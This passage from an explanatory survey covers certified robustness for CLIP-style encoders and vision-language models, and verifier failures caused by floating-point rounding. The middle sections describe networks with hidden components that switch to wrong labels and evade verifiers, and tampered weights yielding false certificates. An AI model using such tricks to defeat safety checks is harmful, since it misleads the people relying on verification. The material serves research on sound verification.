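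The label set must also stay fixed. Adding "the light is off" could reduce the number of noisy copies classified as "red", so the system would need a new certificate. Removing "amber" would leave the certificate valid, because every noisy copy classified as "red" would still be classified that way.

Image embeddings can be reused for new prompts, however. Nirala and colleagues store the embeddings of 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and compare them with any new set of prompts. This cut certification time from 67 to 1.4 seconds per ImageNet picture without changing the radii. A faster version draws samples from a fitted bell curve instead, but its radii are only estimates.

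These radii apply after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides colour values by about 0.27. A radius of 0.5 after preprocessing is only about 0.13 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Nirala's team describes CLIP's robustness in the original image space as "quite limited". CLIP also loses accuracy quickly as the noise grows, because it was trained on clean pictures.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself, so that one result can serve many tasks. They average the embeddings of noisy copies and prove that an attack of L2 size ε leaves the average's cosine with the clean embedding at no less than

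2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings. If c is 0.8, S is 0.9, and at a noise level of σ = 0.5, an attack of size 0.25 leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.56. A small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it are meant to raise S.

For classification, a final layer was trained on 50 ImageNet classes. With SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style encoder, clean accuracy was 97.7% and certified accuracy was 81.3% at a radius of 0.5, about the same as with ordinary smoothing on the same task. This task is much easier than choosing among all thousand classes from prompts alone.

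Matching pictures to captions is harder because many captions are nearly alike. At σ = 0.25, Xia's team reports certified top-1 accuracies of 20.6% at a radius of 0.25 and 16.0% at 0.5. These figures look too high for the team's own formula. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.25 to a rival, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, certifying a radius of 0.5 would require an S above 0.999999, which 10,000 noisy copies cannot establish. The average S for this encoder on ImageNet was about 0.97.

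A certificate can also cover changes in meaning instead of pixels. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use two prompts to define a direction in embedding space, such as from "gyoza" to "triangular gyoza". They rotate a picture's embedding along it and solve for the exact points where the label changes. In their example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact for that path, but it doesn't guarantee that a real photograph of triangular gyoza has an embedding on the path, and it doesn't cover an attacker who changes pixels.

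### Certifying an open-ended answer

Now suppose the system asks, "What is happening at the crossing?" If every distinct string of text counts as a separate label, harmless changes of wording split the vote and almost nothing gets a certificate. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Consider three:

- A: "A woman is crossing with a pram."
- B: "A woman is crossing."
- C: "A woman is crossing with a dog."

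Answers A, B and C are equivalent for a braking system. In a description read to a blind user, A and C are clearly different, but B could pass as a shorter version of either. Grouping answers by whether they mean the same thing then doesn't produce the separate groups that a vote needs.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a second language model to judge whether each new answer matches one already on a list. Suppose 40% of the noisy copies give A, 20% give B and 40% give C, and the judge matches B with both A and C but doesn't match A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join its group, and the vote is unanimous. If A comes first, followed by C, they form separate groups, B joins whichever the judge checks first, and the largest group has 60% of the votes. The same picture and answers can therefore lead to very different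 radii, depending on the order of the answers.

A sound certificate would need the groups, the judge, its instructions and the model's prompt to be fixed before the vote. It would also need fresh noisy copies for the final count, as in ordinary smoothing. The model and judge together would then form a normal classifier, and the usual proof would apply. The certificate would guarantee only that the judge's verdict stays the same, not that the description is true.

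Attack tests also need a rule for what counts as a correct answer. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it identifies the original object, so a caption could get everything else about the scene wrong and still pass. Xia and colleagues accept a caption if a language model rates its similarity to the clean picture's caption at 0.5 or higher. Robust accuracies from these two tests can't be compared with each other.

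### How far certificates for generated text reach

Seferis's team tested the simplest grouping of answers, harmful or harmless. They held each harmful request fixed, added noise to the accompanying picture, and used Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model, to judge LLaVA 1.6's answers. If most answers are harmless, smoothing gives a radius within which no change to the picture can reverse that majority. With 100 noisy copies, the radius was about half as large as with 10,000, and certification took 2.8 seconds on four large graphics processors. For one of the four requests they plot, most answers were harmful even without an attack, so no certificate was possible.

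The paper also claims that the radius holds for truly harmless answers as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time. This requires the judge to make both kinds of error equally often. Suppose that only 40% of the answers are harmless, and that the judge passes a fifth of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. Its error rate is only 12%, but it counts 52% of the answers as harmless and so wrongly certifies that most of them are.

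A certified majority doesn't make every answer safe. If 90% of the noisy copies lead to harmless answers, the other 10% still lead to harmful ones, so the system must return an answer from the majority. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect certificate.

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can be used on large models such as LLaVA 1.6, which has at least seven billion parameters, far more than any network in the verification competition. The main limit on these certificates is the task. Seferis and colleagues describe how to extend the method to robots with a fixed list of commands and to free text grouped by meaning, but their experiments cover only the harmful-or-harmless case. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not change the text. Adding noise to words is difficult, and *SmoothGuard* (2025), a related defence without certificates, leaves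 the text unchanged because altering it severely reduced performance.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that current guarantees mainly cover the encoder and that certifying the whole chain, from combining picture and text to writing the answer, is still challenging. Xia and colleagues also think this would take too much computation, and they only test their smoothed encoder inside LLaVA against attacks. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, smoothing raised caption accuracy from 1–3% to 63–71%, depending on the attack. On a 224-by-224 picture, that limit allows an L2 change of about 24, roughly 90 times the average radius they certified for CLIP's embeddings at the same noise level.

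Their attacks may also be too weak. In a separate test on the 50 ImageNet classes, the smoothed CLIP's accuracy barely changed as the L2 radius grew from 0.5 to 16, ending at about 86%. A strong attack should succeed more often when the allowed change to the image is 32 times as large. These attacks aimed to distort the embedding rather than change the final label, so an adaptive attack on the label might succeed considerably more often.

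## Verifier errors on deployed networks

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, with exact arithmetic. The deployed network runs on a chip that rounds the result of almost every operation. It can therefore give a different answer from the formula for the same image, so a property proved for the formula can be false for the deployed network.

### Why the order of a sum matters

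Chips usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. This makes the sum of three numbers depend on their order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

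(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

A single unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits that work into parallel parts. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and how many images the program processes at once. On some systems, the order changes from run to run.

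### The first attacks on rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate robustness certificates for ordinary networks. They adversarially trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and chose 64 pictures that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified. They dimmed each picture until the verifier could only just certify it. They then found the picture closest to being misclassified within the certified range of perturbations, and made tiny random changes to it to see whether rounding errors would change the network's answer. The network gave a wrong answer in 82 of 320 cases (64 pictures, each tested with five ways of computing the network's convolutions). With one of the five, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, it misclassified half of the pictures.

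CROWN's looser bounds leave some margin for error. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false certifications for the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard could still make it certify falsely with a network built for that purpose.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a behaviour in a network that a complete verifier missed because of rounding errors in its optimisation software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity write in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this trick doesn't work on verifiers that only propagate bounds and round them carefully.

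### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier that rounds carefully rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its final range is sure to contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. It is practically sound only if the range also contains every result that the deployed program could produce.

Theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, as adding 1, 1 and 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point shows. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets 16,777,218 without rounding, so its output range contains only that number. A chip that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the range.

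The verifier's range covers the chip's result if the verifier uses the same precision and adds in the same order as the chip. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

### Networks that react to their environment

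To test real verifiers, Szász's team gave an MNIST network a hidden component that switches it between normal behaviour and wrong labels depending on how the computer rounds. Two versions respond to numerical precision and three to the order of addition. The precision versions were 98.11% accurate in one number format and 0.11% in the other. One of the order versions, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, was 0.11% accurate when it received pictures one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten.

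A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify any picture for these networks. The team ran eight verifiers on 100 test pictures, with these results:

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |

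β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are parts of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues put the second group's success on the harder order test down to luck, since those verifiers may use wider ranges or happen to add in a different order.

The precision failures are more serious because the wrong labels appeared at a precision people use. But the hardest order version behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so a verifier that misses it fails to cover an order that is possible but may be rare in practice.

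### Whether ordinary networks are at risk

All five of those networks came from an adversary who controlled the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in ordinary networks too. The certificates came from a Lipschitz certifier that uses exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too.

False certificates were found for ordinary MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test picture found none. The attack could have missed some, but rounding errors in 32-bit networks are tiny and most certified pictures pass by a comfortable margin.

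Murray then changed the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 test pictures at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found a picture within that radius that the network classified differently. The same kind of tampering produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

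Verifier errors therefore probably have almost no effect on the published certified accuracies of honestly trained 32-bit networks. They are much more dangerous for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe. An attacker who can choose the starting picture, as Jia and Rinard did, can also find false certificates for an honestly trained network, but only on pictures that barely qualify for certification.

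Lower precision narrows the safety margin. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. A radius of 0.009 is still only about 6% of 36/255, the smallest radius in the LipNeXt results, but LipNeXt has many more layers than Murray's networks and also runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Errors in the mathematics and the code

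A certificate can fail for reasons other than rounding in the deployed network. Its user has to trust the mathematics, the verifier's code and the match between the verified model and the deployed one.

Experts usually check a verifier's mathematics by hand, and they can make mistakes, as the false theorem about distribution shift shows. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is an attempt to automate this check. This is hard because a verifier's method must be valid for every possible network. The verifier may take different steps for networks of different designs, so a check that covers one design may miss an error that appears only in another.

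Correct mathematics doesn't help if the code departs from it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in a Lipschitz certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant to a vector's length. For layers with small weights, this made the computed Lipschitz constant too low.
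- If all the scores were equal, the code certified the answer at any radius, although such a picture lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
- With extremely small weights, rounding reduced the computed Lipschitz constant to zero, which also allowed a certificate at any radius.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first fault by rescaling the layers of an ordinary MNIST network without meaningfully changing its sensitivity. The certifier then output a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

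The certifier also had a design flaw. It estimated the most each layer can stretch its input by following one vector through repeated multiplications. No vector can be stretched by more than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

Tobler's team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about programs written in it. The replacement approaches the true value from above and calculates with exact fractions. The team assumed a few standard facts of linear algebra, and Dafny checked the rest of the proof that the code never certifies a false claim about the idealised network.

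The new certifier loses almost no certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, it reached 35.95%, 0.22 points below the old code on the same network. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. A greater drawback is that it handles only simple networks without convolutions. By comparison, the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.141.

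A less demanding repair deals only with rounding in the verifier's calculations. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found that it invalidates the certificates from many existing programs, because the computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. They compute a range that must contain the true radius, rounding outwards at each step, and report its lower end. Simply subtracting a small fixed amount from the computed radius isn't safe in general.

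### Certifying the network as it runs

Exact calculations in the verifier don't make the deployed network exact. Murray's new certifier covers the network's rounding as well. No Lipschitz constant can describe a rounded network, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two pictures are. The certifier therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the idealised network and makes a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies a picture if, for every other label,

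margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. E₁ is a proved limit on how far rounding can change the margin at the original picture, and E₂ is the same limit for every other picture in the ball. If the margin is 0.60, L·ε is 0.45 and the rounding limits are 0.05 each, subtracting all three from the margin leaves 0.05, so the picture is certified. If the rounding limits were 0.10 each, the result would be −0.05 and the picture would not be certified.

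This makes the certificate stricter. The table gives Murray's certified accuracies for 32-bit networks. The last column uses a refinement that also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the actual size of its rounding errors and internal values. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, here in 62 classes.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
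|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 0.3 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding takes up more of the margin there. The bounds on rounding error grow with the norm of the image, while L·ε grows with the radius ε, and CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms relative to their radius. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture.

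The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks. Murray cut the time needed to calculate the CIFAR-10 bounds from hours to about 20 seconds by replacing most of the exact fractions with 64-bit arithmetic whose errors the program tracks. ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knows of that allows for rounding in networks of this size, did far worse in its 32-bit version. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 0.02% when it allowed for rounding.

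Murray's limits hold for any order of addition, which largely solves the order problem for the simple networks the method covers. The user still has to know the precision in advance, and the chip has to round in the standard way. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because each operation can be off by up to one part in 2,048, and over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the possible errors add up to more than the sum itself.

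A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the certifier's roughly 2,000 lines of Python have not been formally verified. Tobler's certifier, by contrast, has verified code, but its theorem applies to a network that computes without rounding.

Networks that use integer arithmetic avoid most of these problems, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't get too large. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach but note that researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

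### Mismatches before the arithmetic starts

The verified and deployed models can differ in more ordinary ways. Developers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it, and the exported copy may pad the edges of an image differently or leave out a preprocessing step. The verifier's proof then applies to the exported copy and may not hold for the deployed network.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition of a network both to run it and to verify it, to try to prevent mismatches between the two. The system is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Another verifier can search for a proof, but Lean must check the result before the system accepts it. A faulty search program may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false one accepted, so users have less code to trust. The proofs don't cover the routines that run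 networks on graphics processors.

### Certificates for secret models

All these checks require access to the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show an outsider that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A company could use one to prove that a verifier had certified its model.

However, these proofs usually work with fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point and lose more precision than floating-point numbers. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) report that earlier protocols used this arithmetic to run methods designed for real numbers, without accounting for the effect on soundness. Rounding could therefore lead to a valid cryptographic proof of a false certificate.

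Azkaban instead uses interval calculations that remain sound in the arithmetic the proof uses. It handles convolutional networks as well as simpler ones, and Das and colleagues describe it as the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge. It also certifies individual fairness, a different property, and produces those proofs up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol.

A customer would also need evidence that the certified model is answering their queries, since a company could certify one model and run another. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that the certified model produced a particular answer, but *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) reports that existing methods require a lot of computation and lose precision because they use fixed-point numbers.
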